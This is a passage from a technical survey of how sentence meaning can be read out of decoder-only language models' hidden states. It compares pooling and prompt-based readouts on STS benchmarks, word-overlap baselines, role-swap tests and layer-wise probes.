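Fodor and colleagues conclude that the transformer models respond too little to sentence structure. However, the adversarial part largely reverses the usual relation between word overlap and meaning, as a naturally written test set does, so it does not hold overlap constant and the baseline scores below zero. Compared with that baseline, the 0.18 for OpenAI's embeddings is evidence of some sensitivity to meaning, although word overlap still strongly influences them.

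The sentences with exchanged words come closer to a controlled comparison, although their word overlap can still vary. In one pair with four exchanges, "paid for the project" becomes "projected increased pay", and the overlap between the full sentences falls to 5/11, or 0.45. People rated pairs with four exchanged elements as less similar than pairs with two. OpenAI's embeddings gave the same order, but the gap between the two groups was much smaller in cosine similarity than in the ratings.

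None of this is clear evidence about decoder-only hidden states. OpenAI's service is the most likely to use a GPT-style model, but Fodor and colleagues describe the underlying model only as a large transformer with further training on human feedback.

### Who did what to whom in decoder-only models

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested three pretrained decoders directly: GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. They began with 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and compared each with two variants:

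- Same meaning, passive: "The author was saved by the lawyer"
- Opposite meaning, active: "The author saved the lawyer"

The embeddings were the hidden states at the full stop, with each dimension standardised before taking cosines. In all three models, the sentence with the opposite meaning was usually closer to the original than the passive was. The estimated share of sentence sets with this result was 77% to 91% for Llama 2, and higher for the other two models. The result also held with mean pooling and across layers. People instead rated the passive as more similar to the original.

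Both variants keep the original's nouns and verb, but the passive adds *was* and *by*, which lowers its Jaccard overlap with the original to 0.67. The active variant has an overlap of 1.0 and the same grammatical structure as the original. The result therefore shows that wording and structure together outweighed meaning, but the states may still encode who saved whom.

A second experiment controlled word overlap better. Denning and colleagues wrote sentences about one person giving something to another in 12 grammatical forms, including a plain active one ("The man gave the woman the milk") and one that opens with "It was the man who". They also wrote a version of each form with the giver and receiver exchanged. Any two forms therefore have the same word overlap whether the roles match or are exchanged.

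The forms differ in up to three features: active or passive voice, whether the receiver follows *to*, and whether the sentence begins with "It was". The table shows which pairs were more similar.

| Grammatical features that differ | GPT-2 | Llama 2 | Persimmon | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Same roles | Same roles | Same roles | Same roles |
| Two | Opposite roles | No difference | No difference | Same roles |
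| Three | Opposite roles | No difference | No difference | Same roles |

(Pairs that differed in none of the three features favored opposite roles in every model. That group appears to include pairs with identical grammar, which always have opposite roles, so the comparison is not balanced.)

Word order could explain why the decoders succeeded on pairs with one difference. Adding *to* or "It was" usually leaves the two people in the same order, so pairs with the same roles also match in order. Switching between active and passive usually reverses the order, and all pairs with three differences include that switch. A vector that reflected noun order but not roles would therefore tend to produce GPT-2's pattern. In the larger models, some sensitivity to roles may have offset the effect of order, or both effects may have been weak.

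Denning and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to separate pairs with the same roles from pairs with opposite roles, and most accuracies stayed below 60%. But they gave the classifier the difference between the two vectors, and a linear classifier can miss role information in that form. Suppose one number in each vector is +1 when the man gives and −1 when the woman gives. The difference is 0 for matching roles and either +2 or −2 for opposite ones, so a single cutoff would get at most three quarters of a balanced test right. They also tried joining the vectors end to end, which has the same problem. The low accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the embeddings lack this information.

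There is also a complete four-cell test on decoders, but for single words. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, used 407 words with several meanings, such as *bank*, and compared activations inside the small networks that process each token separately. Seven of their nine models were decoders, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 70B. They summarized the four average similarities as

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{M_{\text{same word, same meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, different meaning}}}$$

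A positive value means that sharing a word raises similarity more than sharing a meaning does. It was positive in every model, but in GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late ones. In Llama 2 70B it averaged 0.45. The value for the fixed starting vectors was 0.71 to 0.88, so the layers seem to reduce the initial influence of word form. Pooled sentence vectors may behave differently.

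### Requirements for a fair test

A fair test needs sentence pairs with the same meaning and pairs with different meanings, each at both high and low word overlap. PAWS covers only high overlap. Shuffling tests have the same limit and also lack paraphrases. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) reports that shuffling a text's words changed GPT-2's pooled states less than BERT's. Without a paraphrase for comparison, this could reflect GPT-2's generally high cosines as easily as a lack of sensitivity to meaning. Denning and colleagues included pairs with few shared words in their first experiment, but the same-meaning pairs were active and the opposite-meaning pairs were passive, so grammar could account for the difference.

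The test should also include simple baselines on the same sentences, such as Jaccard overlap and mean pooling of the decoder's input token embeddings, which shows how well the model does before any layer has combined the words. If the sentences differ by swapped words, the distance between those words should be a baseline too. A model's score is evidence of sentence meaning only to the extent that it exceeds the baseline scores.

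Finally, the test should use sentences from several writers and keep some writers' sentences out of any tuning. Frias's correction for overlap seemed useful until it was tried on sentences from another session. Fodor and colleagues found something similar when they trained small networks to predict similarity ratings from the transformers' embeddings. With a random split of STS3k, the correlations reached 0.7 to 0.8, but no network trained only on the ordinary pairs learned to handle the adversarial ones. More than one person should also label the pairs, because one reader may count a change such as *must* to *should* as a reversal and another may count it as a minor edit. Frias's released corpus has space for independent labels, but it was still empty when the study came out.

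## Agreement with human similarity ratings under different readouts

The tests so far used sentences that researchers wrote or selected to separate meaning from wording. Most work on sentence embeddings relies instead on the semantic textual similarity (STS) benchmarks, which test whether a model's cosine similarities rank ordinary sentence pairs in the same order as human ratings do. STS is a weaker test of how much wording matters, but researchers have applied it to many readouts of the same models, so it shows how much a score can change with the readout while the weights stay fixed.

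### The rating scale and the rank correlation

*SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) uses a similarity scale from 0, for sentences with nothing in common, to 5, for sentences that mean the same thing. A 2 means that the sentences share some details but are not equivalent, as with "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together". In the 2017 round, five crowd workers rated most pairs, and the average of their ratings became the official score. The STS Benchmark (STS-B) contains 8,628 English pairs from the 2012 to 2017 rounds, taken from news, image captions and web forums, with 1,379 set aside for testing.

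The usual score today is Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the pairs once by human rating and once by cosine, takes the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each pair, and, if there are no ties, computes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

for $n$ pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

Six pairs that Cer and colleagues published as hard cases show the arithmetic. The system is ECNU, the overall winner in 2017.

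| Pair | People (rank) | ECNU (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| A cook preparing food / making food | 5.0 (1) | 4.1 (3) |
| A man in a deserted field / outside in the field | 4.0 (2) | 3.1 (5) |
| A girl in water without goggles / with goggles | 3.0 (3) | 4.6 (2) |
| A man carrying a canoe with a dog / a dog carrying a man in a canoe | 1.8 (4) | 4.7 (1) |
| A young girl / a young boy with a woman | 1.0 (5) | 3.3 (4) |
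| Children watching a movie / picture day for the boys | 0.2 (6) | 2.3 (6) |

The squared rank differences sum to 24, so $\rho = 1 - 144/210 = 0.31$. On the full STS-B test set, ECNU scored 81 on Pearson's correlation, the official measure at the time, which also accounts for the size of the gaps between scores. ECNU ranked the canoe pair, a lexical distractor of the kind discussed earlier, as the most similar of the six.

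Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, so a model whose cosines all lie between 0.98 and 1 can still score 100. Uniformly high cosines, which complicated the word-replacement tests, affect the score here only if they also change the order of the pairs.

### What word overlap alone scores

A score of 60 means little without knowing what a program that ignores sentence structure would get. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2024), in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, built an unusually pure baseline. They gave every token in BERT's vocabulary a random vector of 768 numbers and averaged these vectors over each sentence. Random vectors of that length are almost at right angles to each other, so the cosine between two sentences without repeated words comes to roughly

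$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}$$

where $|A|$ and $|B|$ count the words in each. For the car-and-truck anchor and its paraphrase, this gives the same 0.76 as mean pooling over fixed word vectors did earlier. The random vectors contain no information about what any word means, so such a baseline can only count matches.

On the 2012 STS data, the random vectors scored 34.7 with a plain average, and BERT's own states scored 45.1. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius then weighted each token by $\log(N/\text{df})$, where $N$ is the number of texts in a reference collection and df is the number that contain the token, so common words such as *the* get little weight. This raised the random vectors to 55.4 and BERT's states to 57.5, shrinking BERT's lead from about ten points to two.

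*ReverseEOL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 35.5 with mean pooling and 14.9 with last-token pooling for LLaMA-2 7B on the same 2012 data. The comparison is rough because the two papers use different tokenizers and test code, but a seven-billion-parameter model with an unsuitable readout seems to do no better on this test than random numbers.

STS-B has similar baselines. BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, reached 32 in Herbold (2023), *Semantic similarity prediction is better than other semantic similarity measures*, partly because it gives many pairs a score of exactly zero. Averages of ordinary word vectors did better, and Cer and colleagues measured Pearson correlations of 41 for GloVe and 57 for word2vec. An average that gives frequent words less weight and removes the directions that all sentences share reached 72. Herbold got 82 from a small encoder trained for similarity.

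A decoder readout that scores below about 60 on STS-B shows no advantage over averaged word vectors, and one that scores in the low 70s shows only a slight advantage.

### One set of weights, many readouts

Zhang and colleagues compared several readouts on two decoders without training either. The table gives their STS-B results, and the last column gives Lin and colleagues' results for LLaMA-2 7B.

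| Readout | LLaMA-2 7B, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues | LLaMA-2 7B, Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 12.3 | 28.1 | 42.1 |
| Last-token pooling | 45.7 | 28.5 | 31.5 |
| Position-weighted mean | 58.0 | 34.1 | – |
| Averaged value vectors | 63.0 | 63.2 | – |
| Repeated input (Echo) | 71.9 | – | 77.8 |
| One-word prompt (PromptEOL) | 75.3 | 67.8 | 76.8 |
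| Eight prompts (MetaEOL) | 76.9 | 71.7 | 81.7 |
| One-word prompt, attention output only | 76.7 | 77.5 | – |

In the first column, changing the readout raises the same model's score from 12 to 77. A researcher who tried only mean pooling would conclude that LLaMA-2 encodes almost nothing about sentence similarity, even though the one-word prompt brings its score close to those of small encoders trained for the purpose.

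Lin and colleagues found that mean pooling did better than last-token pooling on the main STS comparison, while Zhang and colleagues found that it did far worse. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. Lin and colleagues read layer 27 throughout. Zhang and colleagues averaged layers 20 to 27 for mean pooling but used the last layer for last-token pooling and the position-weighted mean, so their first three rows differ in layer as well as token weighting. Layer choice alone probably doesn't explain their mean-pooling score of 12, though, because averaging over all layers gave 11 and averaging over the deeper half also gave 12. *GenEOL* (2024) lists 43 for a plain token average in Mistral-7B, close to the figure from Lin and colleagues. On another STS dataset, SICK-R, the two papers report similar scores, with 46 and 50 for mean pooling and 74 and 73 for the one-word prompt.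 The very low 12 may depend on a detail of one test setup, but both papers show a large advantage for prompts.

Muennighoff's position-weighted mean worked well for LLaMA-2, but for Qwen3-8B it scored only six points above the plain average, so reweighting the same states is evidently not a reliable fix.

### The first token in the average

A single oversized vector may be one reason mean pooling fails. In many decoders, the first token becomes an attention sink, drawing most of the attention despite having little meaning. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that nearly 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B went to the marker that opens the sequence. The paper argues that sinks are useful because they keep information from mixing too much between tokens.

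*BOS Summary* (2026) notes that the first token's attention output does not depend on the rest of the input, because under causal attention that token can attend only to itself. LLaMA and Mistral models always begin with the same opening marker, according to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), while Qwen models do not. LLaMA's first state is therefore the same very large vector for every sentence. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes a first token with a huge hidden state but unusually small key and value vectors, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the growth to one layer, after which the vector keeps a stable direction. But *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found such large values in Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models only when the input included the opening marker.

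A vector that is the same for every sentence might seem harmless to a rank correlation, but it can change the order of the pairs. Let $s$ be the marker's state, $K$ its length, and $S$ and $S'$ the sums of the other token states in two sentences. Mean pooling divides $s + S$ by the number of tokens, which the cosine ignores. If $S$ and $S'$ are at right angles to $s$ and much shorter than it, then

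$$\cos(s+S,\ s+S') \approx 1 - \frac{\|S - S'\|^2}{2K^2}$$

Since $K$ is the same for every pair, the ranking now follows the distance between the two sums instead of the angle between them, and that distance depends on sentence length. Suppose two sentences have sums that point in the same direction, but one sum is 7 units long and the other 14. Their squared distance is 49. Two other sentences have sums that are both 7 units long, with a cosine of 0.6, so their squared distance is about 39. The first pair would score 1.0 and the second 0.6 without the marker, but adding it ranks the second pair higher.

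This explanation is a hypothesis, since none of these papers measures STS with and without the first token in the average. Some results from Zhang and colleagues support it indirectly. Before a layer computes queries, keys and values, it rescales every token's state to a standard size, which removes the marker's advantage in size. On STS-B, averaged queries scored 53 and averaged keys 56, while a plain average of the hidden states they are computed from scored 12.

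Mean pooling scored 0.3 out of 100 on SciFact, a retrieval task that matches a one-sentence claim to a much longer abstract, but 47.5 on ArguAna, where both texts are full-length arguments. This pattern would be expected if length distorts the cosines. However, an oversized first token cannot be the only cause, because averaged queries and keys also failed on SciFact, with scores of 1.8 and 0.9. A simple, direct test would be to leave the first token out of the average and compute the correlation again.

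### Repeating the sentence

Echo embeddings, which Springer and colleagues introduced in 2024, work around causal attention by giving the model the text twice and averaging only the states of the second copy. In "A red car hit the blue truck. A red car hit the blue truck", the second *car* can attend to *truck* in the first copy, so its state can reflect the whole event.

Echo raised LLaMA-2 7B's score to 72 in one paper and 78 in the other, but it processes twice as many tokens. The added context may not explain the whole gain. Echo averages only the second copy, which leaves out the first token of the sequence, so if the attention sink spoils mean pooling, Echo removes that problem too. Averaging a single copy without its first token would separate the two effects.

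### One-word prompts

A decoder's last state mostly reflects the next token, so another approach is to make the next token a summary of the sentence. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models*, did this with a method they called PromptEOL, short for "explicit one word limitation". For the anchor, the full input is

> This sentence: "A red car hit the blue truck" means in one word: "

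and the embedding is the state at the final quotation mark. The colon and opening quotation mark are there to stop the model from predicting punctuation.

Without the phrase "in one word" in the prompt, a decoder tends to start a longer explanation, often with *The*. Jiang and colleagues compared the final state for "A jockey riding a horse" with the vectors of the words in the vocabulary. When the prompt included the phrase, the closest word was *equestrian*, which does not occur in the sentence. Removing the phrase made the closest words ones like *The*, which could begin almost any explanation.

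They got the idea from a prompt for BERT, in which the model fills a gap just before a full stop. The full stop already restricts the answer to one word. Removing it lowered BERT's correlation on the STS-B development set from 73 to 34, so a low score for a prompt may reflect its phrasing more than the model.

In 2023 Jiang and colleagues tested OPT, Meta's family of open decoders with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Even a simpler prompt without the one-word limit beat both mean pooling and last-token pooling at every size. Larger models were not always better, and the 66-billion-parameter model did worse on STS than the 6.7-billion one. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 with Qwen2.5, where the 3-billion model did best among sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion.

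Jiang and colleagues also put an example, a sentence with its one-word summary, before the input. Of 300 candidate examples, about 98% helped the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model, but only one helped the smallest OPT model. They chose the example for each model by its score on the STS-B development set, so these results draw on human ratings, unlike those from the prompt without an example.

Later methods added to the same prompt. MetaEOL averages the vectors from eight prompts, each written for a different task. GenEOL has a language model reword the sentence several ways and averages the embeddings of the rewordings. On Mistral-7B, *GenEOL* reports STS-B scores of 76 for PromptEOL, 78 for MetaEOL and 82 for GenEOL with eight rewordings. Token prepending inserts each layer's last-token state at the front of the next layer's input, so that early tokens can draw on a summary of the whole text.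 Contrastive prompting uses a second prompt to steer the final state away from inessential content. Lin and colleagues found that these two methods added only 0.3 and 0.2 points, respectively, to the original prompt's score over seven STS datasets.

ReverseEOL runs the sentence through the model a second time with its words in reverse order, as "truck blue the hit car red A", tells the model that the sentence is reversed, and averages the two vectors. In the reversed pass, each word can attend to the words that originally came after it, which causal attention prevents in the first pass. For LLaMA-2 7B, this raised PromptEOL's average score from 74.9 to 78.7. Adding a second prompt on the sentence in its normal order helped much less. The vectors from three different prompts were very similar, scoring above 0.9 on a measure that compares whole sets of embeddings (maximum 1).

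As a control, Lin and colleagues shuffled the words at random instead of reversing them, and the STS average still rose to 76.7, about half the gain from reversal. A random order destroys most of the information about who did what to whom, so the improved agreement implies that the human ratings depend heavily on which words the sentences contain.

### Averaging attention values

Zhang and colleagues looked for sentence meaning in the attention values instead of the hidden states. Since values are what later tokens take from a sentence, they reasoned that these should represent its meaning better than states trained to predict one token. Their method, value aggregation, averages the value vectors over the $T$ tokens of the input and then over a chosen set of layers $\mathcal{L}$:

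$$e = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|} \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t^{(\ell)}$$

Here $v_t^{(\ell)}$ joins the values from all attention heads. The set $\mathcal{L}$, chosen on separate data, covers layers 20 to 27 in LLaMA-2 7B and five layers near the end of Qwen3-8B. The method needs no prompt and only one pass through the model. In Qwen3-8B, the vector has 1,024 numbers instead of 4,096 because groups of heads share values.

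Zhang and colleagues conclude that attention values encode sentence semantics better than hidden states do. In their test of matching the two halves of a document, averaged hidden states did best in the first few layers and then declined, while averaged values improved steadily with depth and were clearly ahead in the deeper layers. In a separate test of how well a classifier could predict the next token, hidden states outperformed values by 15 to 20 percentage points.

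Whether that is right depends on the sense of "encode". A layer computes each value from the hidden state below it, by rescaling the state (LN, for layer normalization) and multiplying by a fixed matrix $W_V$. The multiplication is linear, so the average can move inside it:

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t^{(\ell)} = \left( \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{LN}\big(h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big) \right) W_V^{(\ell)}$$

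Averaging values at one layer is therefore the same as mean-pooling the rescaled hidden states and applying a fixed linear map. The values cannot contain information that is missing from the hidden states. They can only make that information count for more in the cosine similarity, by weighting tokens equally and by stretching some directions and shrinking others. Their steady improvement with depth is good evidence that the decline of averaged hidden states was at least partly due to the readout.

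Averaged queries and keys are computed from the same rescaled states as values, but with different matrices. They scored 53 and 56 on STS-B, against 62 for values in that comparison, which suggests that most of the improvement over 12 on this test does not depend on using values in particular. The choice of values matters much more on SciFact, where they scored 52 and queries and keys scored close to zero.

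Layer depth also mattered less on STS-B than on retrieval. On STS-B, values from the first fifth of LLaMA-2's layers scored 58.5, and values from the chosen layers scored 63.0. On SciFact, a retrieval task, the scores were 31.5 and 54.6. The first six or so layers can combine little information across words, which suggests that much of value aggregation's STS-B score comes from the words themselves.

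A plain average treats all tokens alike. Zhang and colleagues next weighted the values by the attention that the last token pays to each:

$$z_T^{(\ell)} = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \alpha_{T,j}^{(\ell)}\, v_j^{(\ell)}$$

with separate weights for each head. Without a prompt, this did worse than the plain average on STS-B, at 59 for LLaMA-2 and 42 for Qwen3-8B. With the PromptEOL prompt, where the last token is the final quotation mark, the scores rose to 77 and 72.

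The last refinement, aligned weighted value aggregation, multiplies the result by the layer's output matrix $W_O$, which gives $a_T^{(\ell)} = z_T^{(\ell)} W_O^{(\ell)}$. This is the attention term that the layer adds to the last token's hidden state. The embedding is thus the prompted last-token state without the starting vector, the contributions of the token-by-token networks, or those of the layers outside the chosen set. LLaMA-2's score barely changed, at 76.7, while Qwen3-8B's rose to 77.5, almost ten points above ordinary PromptEOL. For Qwen3-8B, this step also replaces attention weights averaged across heads with each head's own weights.

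Zhang and colleagues also tried a prompt about the text that would follow the sentence, in line with their view of meaning as a distribution over continuations. It scored slightly lower on STS-B (73 and 76) but had the highest average over their 14 tasks, 55.0 for LLaMA-2 and 56.8 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 50.8 and 52.7 for MetaEOL. Embedding about 89,000 texts took roughly 40 minutes with the aligned method and 279 minutes with MetaEOL, which uses eight passes.

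### Does a prompt reveal meaning or compute it?

The increase from 46 to 75 for LLaMA-2 has two possible explanations. The sentence's states may already contain its meaning, with the prompt directing attention to it, or the model may compute a summary while processing the prompt, as it would if a user asked for one. The difference matters little for building a search index, but it affects what we can conclude about the sentence's own vectors. If the model computes a summary, the higher score is evidence of what the model can do with a sentence, not of where its ordinary states place that sentence in the embedding space.

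Because attention is causal, the words after the sentence cannot alter the states of the sentence's tokens, and the words before it are the same for every input. Everything in the final vector that is specific to the sentence must therefore come from states computed before the model processes "means in one word". But those closing words add half a dozen tokens, and each passes through every layer, so the model can still do a lot of new computation. The prompt resembles a very strong probe, with the model's own layers as the classifier, so its success does not show that the information was easy to extract.

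When Zhang and colleagues added the one-word prompt but still averaged the values over all tokens, LLaMA-2's STS-B score rose only from 63.0 to 63.6. It reached 77 only when they weighted the values by the last token instead. On the first reading, the larger gain comes from the last token giving more weight to the informative values. On the second, the values at the prompt's own tokens already contain a summary from earlier layers, and the last token draws on it.

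*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Mantha, 2026) offers some evidence that a one-word prompt makes a decoder compute information that the plain last state lacks. Mantha embedded exam questions and answer options separately with frozen decoders, then trained two small networks to bring each question close to its correct answer. Such networks can amplify features too faint to affect the raw cosine, so if the prompt only made existing information visible to the cosine, training should have removed most of its advantage. Yet with the decoder Granite-4.2-3B, accuracy on validation questions was 37.5% with plain last-token vectors and 50.1% with the prompt, where guessing gives 25%. After Mantha tuned the learning rate, the figures were 45.3% and 55.3%, although the prompted version then also used states from two more layers.

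The evidence is indirect. Mantha's prompt for questions includes the phrase "is answered in one word", which encourages the model to recall medical knowledge. Judging whether sentences are similar may not require that recall. His networks also received only the last token's state, so the missing information may have been available at other tokens.

Two experiments would better separate the readings. The first would split the attention output at the final quotation mark, which is a sum over positions, into the parts from the sentence's tokens and the prompt's tokens. If the sentence part alone kept the score near 77, the prompt would mainly be selecting information already there. If the score fell toward 63, the summary would depend on computation at the prompt's tokens. The second experiment would train two equally small networks on pairs with balanced word overlap, one using the unprompted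 states of all the sentence's tokens and the other using the prompted final state. Equal performance would favor the first reading.

### What STS cannot show

In many STS pairs, rated similarity rises with word overlap, which is why random token vectors do so well. Some of this correlation comes from how organizers collected the data. For the 2017 round, Cer and colleagues used sums of word vectors to find caption pairs likely to overlap in meaning. When Fodor and colleagues wrote pairs in which word overlap did not track rated similarity, averaged word vectors no longer agreed with the ratings at all.

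Look-alike sentences are also too rare to affect the score much. Suppose ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 5, and one pair in a hundred resembles the canoe pair, with a rating of 1.8. If a model ranks all of these pairs at the top but orders everything else correctly, each one is misplaced by about 64% of the list, but the correlation is still about 0.975. The model could therefore get who did what to whom wrong in every such pair and lose less than 0.03.

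People rate sentences as more similar when they share a topic, even if the sentences contradict each other. They rated the descriptions of the girl with goggles and the girl without them at 3.0. This is sensible on a scale of overall similarity, but a model with a perfect STS score would still place some contradictory sentences fairly close together.

Small differences between high scores also deserve caution. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) took sets of 50 STS pairs from narrow bands of the scale and had people judge how related the sentences were, a slightly broader notion than similarity. Within a band, the relatedness and similarity rankings correlated at only 0.19 to 0.49. Correlations usually fall when the range is narrow, but the result suggests that the finer ordering of STS pairs depends a good deal on how raters are asked to judge them.

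One-word prompts may suit STS for a related reason. The natural one-word summary of the anchor is something like *collision*, which also fits both the paraphrase and the distractor "A blue car hit the red truck". A vector shaped by that prediction would match people's ratings on most ordinary pairs without recording which vehicle was red. The final state contains more than its most likely next word, so it may record the colors anyway, but STS scores can't show whether it does. Denning and colleagues read out the full stop and the mean for their role-swapped sentences, and the closest equivalents of both do poorly in the STS comparison. Testing the same sentences with a one-word prompt, or with its attention output alone, would show whether the better readouts also capture who did what to whom.

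## Probes and subtraction experiments across layers

A low similarity score can mean that a model's hidden states lack information about meaning, or only that the score misses it. Probes help distinguish these cases because they learn which parts of a vector to use. A related method is to subtract an estimate of the sentence's meaning from its vector and measure what changes. Both methods work at any layer, and researchers who have used them disagree about which layer makes meaning easiest to extract.

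### What a probe's accuracy means

If a probe trained on frozen vectors predicts a label accurately on new examples, something in the vectors correlates with that label. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a probe that detects whether a translation model's input is in English or French.

High accuracy can also come from the probe itself. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can almost always separate 4,097 examples into any two groups, including groups chosen by coin toss. High accuracy on the training sentences therefore doesn't show that the vectors encode the property being tested, and accuracy on new sentences can mislead if those sentences reuse words from the training set. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes that a probe's accuracy depends on both what the vectors encode and what the probe can learn, so it varies with the size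 of the probe, the amount of data and the training settings.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to help show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorization. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels have no linguistic content, the probe can only memorize them. If a probe scored 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task, memorization might account for most of its success. A control score of 55% would be much better evidence that the embeddings encode the property being tested.

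Control tasks do not rule out shortcuts based on single words. A probe for whether a sentence describes a collision could just detect *hit* or *struck*, and an average of fixed word vectors would be enough for that. Training the same probe on those averages gives a baseline for single-word cues. A stronger test is to predict which vehicle is red in the sentences about the car and the truck, because the anchor and the distractor have identical averages of fixed word vectors.

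*What do your logits know?* (2026) adds that probes measure whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. This limits what we can learn from probes about how a model works, but it matters less for sentence embeddings, because anyone who stores the vectors can train the same probe on them.

### Reading the words at each layer

Rizwan and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to identify the input token from its hidden state $h$. The probe applies a learned matrix $W$ and offset $b$, then compares the result with the input vector $e_v$ of every item in the vocabulary:

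$$z = Wh + b, \qquad s_v = \frac{z \cdot e_v}{\|z\|\,\|e_v\|}$$

The item with the highest $s_v$ is the probe's guess. The training data were 50-token passages from Wikipedia.

The probe was highly accurate in the earliest layers and least accurate across roughly the middle half of the network. Its accuracy partly recovered in later layers, then fell again near the output. The network therefore does not steadily replace information about wording with information about meaning as depth increases.

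Other methods can recover a text exactly from one layer's states, so the low point in the middle does not show that the model has lost the words. The probe's design may also favor early layers. $W$ starts as the identity matrix, which leaves a state unchanged, and a weak penalty keeps it close to the identity. Early states are still similar to the input vectors, so the probe starts out nearly correct there. In deeper layers it has to learn a new mapping from little data. For states of 4,096 numbers, $W$ has about 16.8 million weights, but the usual limit of 3,000 training passages provides only 150,000 tokens.

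Rizwan and colleagues describe no control task, so part of the mid-depth drop may reflect how hard the mapping is to learn. The later recovery is harder to explain this way, although some decoders use the same vectors for input and output, which could make late states easier to map back.

Rizwan and colleagues measured meaning by scoring sentence embeddings from every layer on tasks from MTEB, a large collection of embedding benchmarks. They used mean pooling for pretrained and instruction-tuned models and last-token pooling for embedding models. Some MTEB tasks compare the embeddings directly, and others train a small classifier on them.

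Scores on classification, pair classification, retrieval and STS rose in the early layers, dipped at about 40–60% of the network's depth and then recovered. The best layer was usually among the last few, but not always the last. In the embedding models, scores stayed level or rose slowly through the middle layers and then rose sharply. Clustering scores generally improved with depth, while reranking scores barely changed.

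Wording and meaning were therefore both hard to read at about the same depth. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that the model suppresses surface form there before it has fully organized the meaning. But some benchmark tasks, such as detecting toxic comments, can depend heavily on individual words. If word identity is harder to read in the middle layers, that could also lower scores on those tasks.

That concern also applies to another test, in which probes on Gemma 3 12B predicted which sense of a word a sentence used. Accuracy again dipped in the middle layers and partly recovered, but the later layers did no better than the early ones. Many words appear mostly in one sense, so a probe can often predict the sense from the word alone. The dip is therefore not independent evidence that the model represents meaning poorly in the middle layers.

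### Grammar and plausibility in minimal pairs

*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) compares form with meaning using pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, extending a method from *Decoding Probing* (2024). One of its 67,000 English grammar pairs is "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". One of its 49,340 English concept pairs is "Helmet can absorb shocks" and "Cap can absorb shocks".

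At each layer, they trained a linear classifier on the last token's state to decide whether a sentence was acceptable. They tested base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. As a control, they gave each sentence a fixed random vector and trained the same classifier on those. If the classifier scores $p$ on the model's states and $b$ on the random vectors, the corrected score is

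$$p\left(1 + \frac{0.5 - b}{0.5}\right) = 2p(1-b)$$

A score of 0.80 with a control score of 0.60 becomes 0.64, while a control score of 0.50 leaves it unchanged.

All six models scored higher on grammar than on concepts. Scores for grammar also reached 95% of their peak in earlier layers than scores for concepts did. Chat training barely changed the probe results. At the last layer, probes scored 97% on syntax, but the models scored only 56.1% when prompted to choose the better sentence. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) reports a similar gap for complex analogies, where prompting did not always bring out information that probes could detect.

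He and colleagues conclude that the models have a stronger grasp of form than of meaning, but the comparison is weak evidence about sentence embeddings. Detecting "Mice was" takes only two adjacent words, while judging the helmet pair requires knowledge about helmets, so the tasks differ in difficulty as well as in kind. The random vectors test whether the classifier can succeed by recognizing particular sentences, but they do not control for word combinations like "Mice was". An embedding could also represent exactly what "A cup adds air to a mixture" means without marking it as implausible.

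### Learning a better distance

Sentence similarity is a matter of degree, so Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, trained a probe to predict distances instead of labels. It multiplies each sentence vector $r$ by a matrix $M$ with $k$ rows, which reduces the vector to $k$ numbers. Training adjusts $M$ so that the distance between two projected sentences matches $y_{ij}$, the difference in meaning according to human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1:

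$$\text{loss} = \big(\|Mr_i - Mr_j\| - y_{ij}\big)^2$$

If a small $k$ works well, a few directions in the vector hold most of the relevant information, and an ordinary distance obscures it by including the many other directions.

Each combination of layer and $k$ has its own matrix, trained on the STS Benchmark (STS-B). The table gives rank correlations with human ratings for a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter open reproduction of Llama, averaged over ten runs.

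| Numbers kept ($k$) | Layer 2 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 | Layer 17 | Layer 23 | Layer 29 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 128 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 4,096 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| No projection | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

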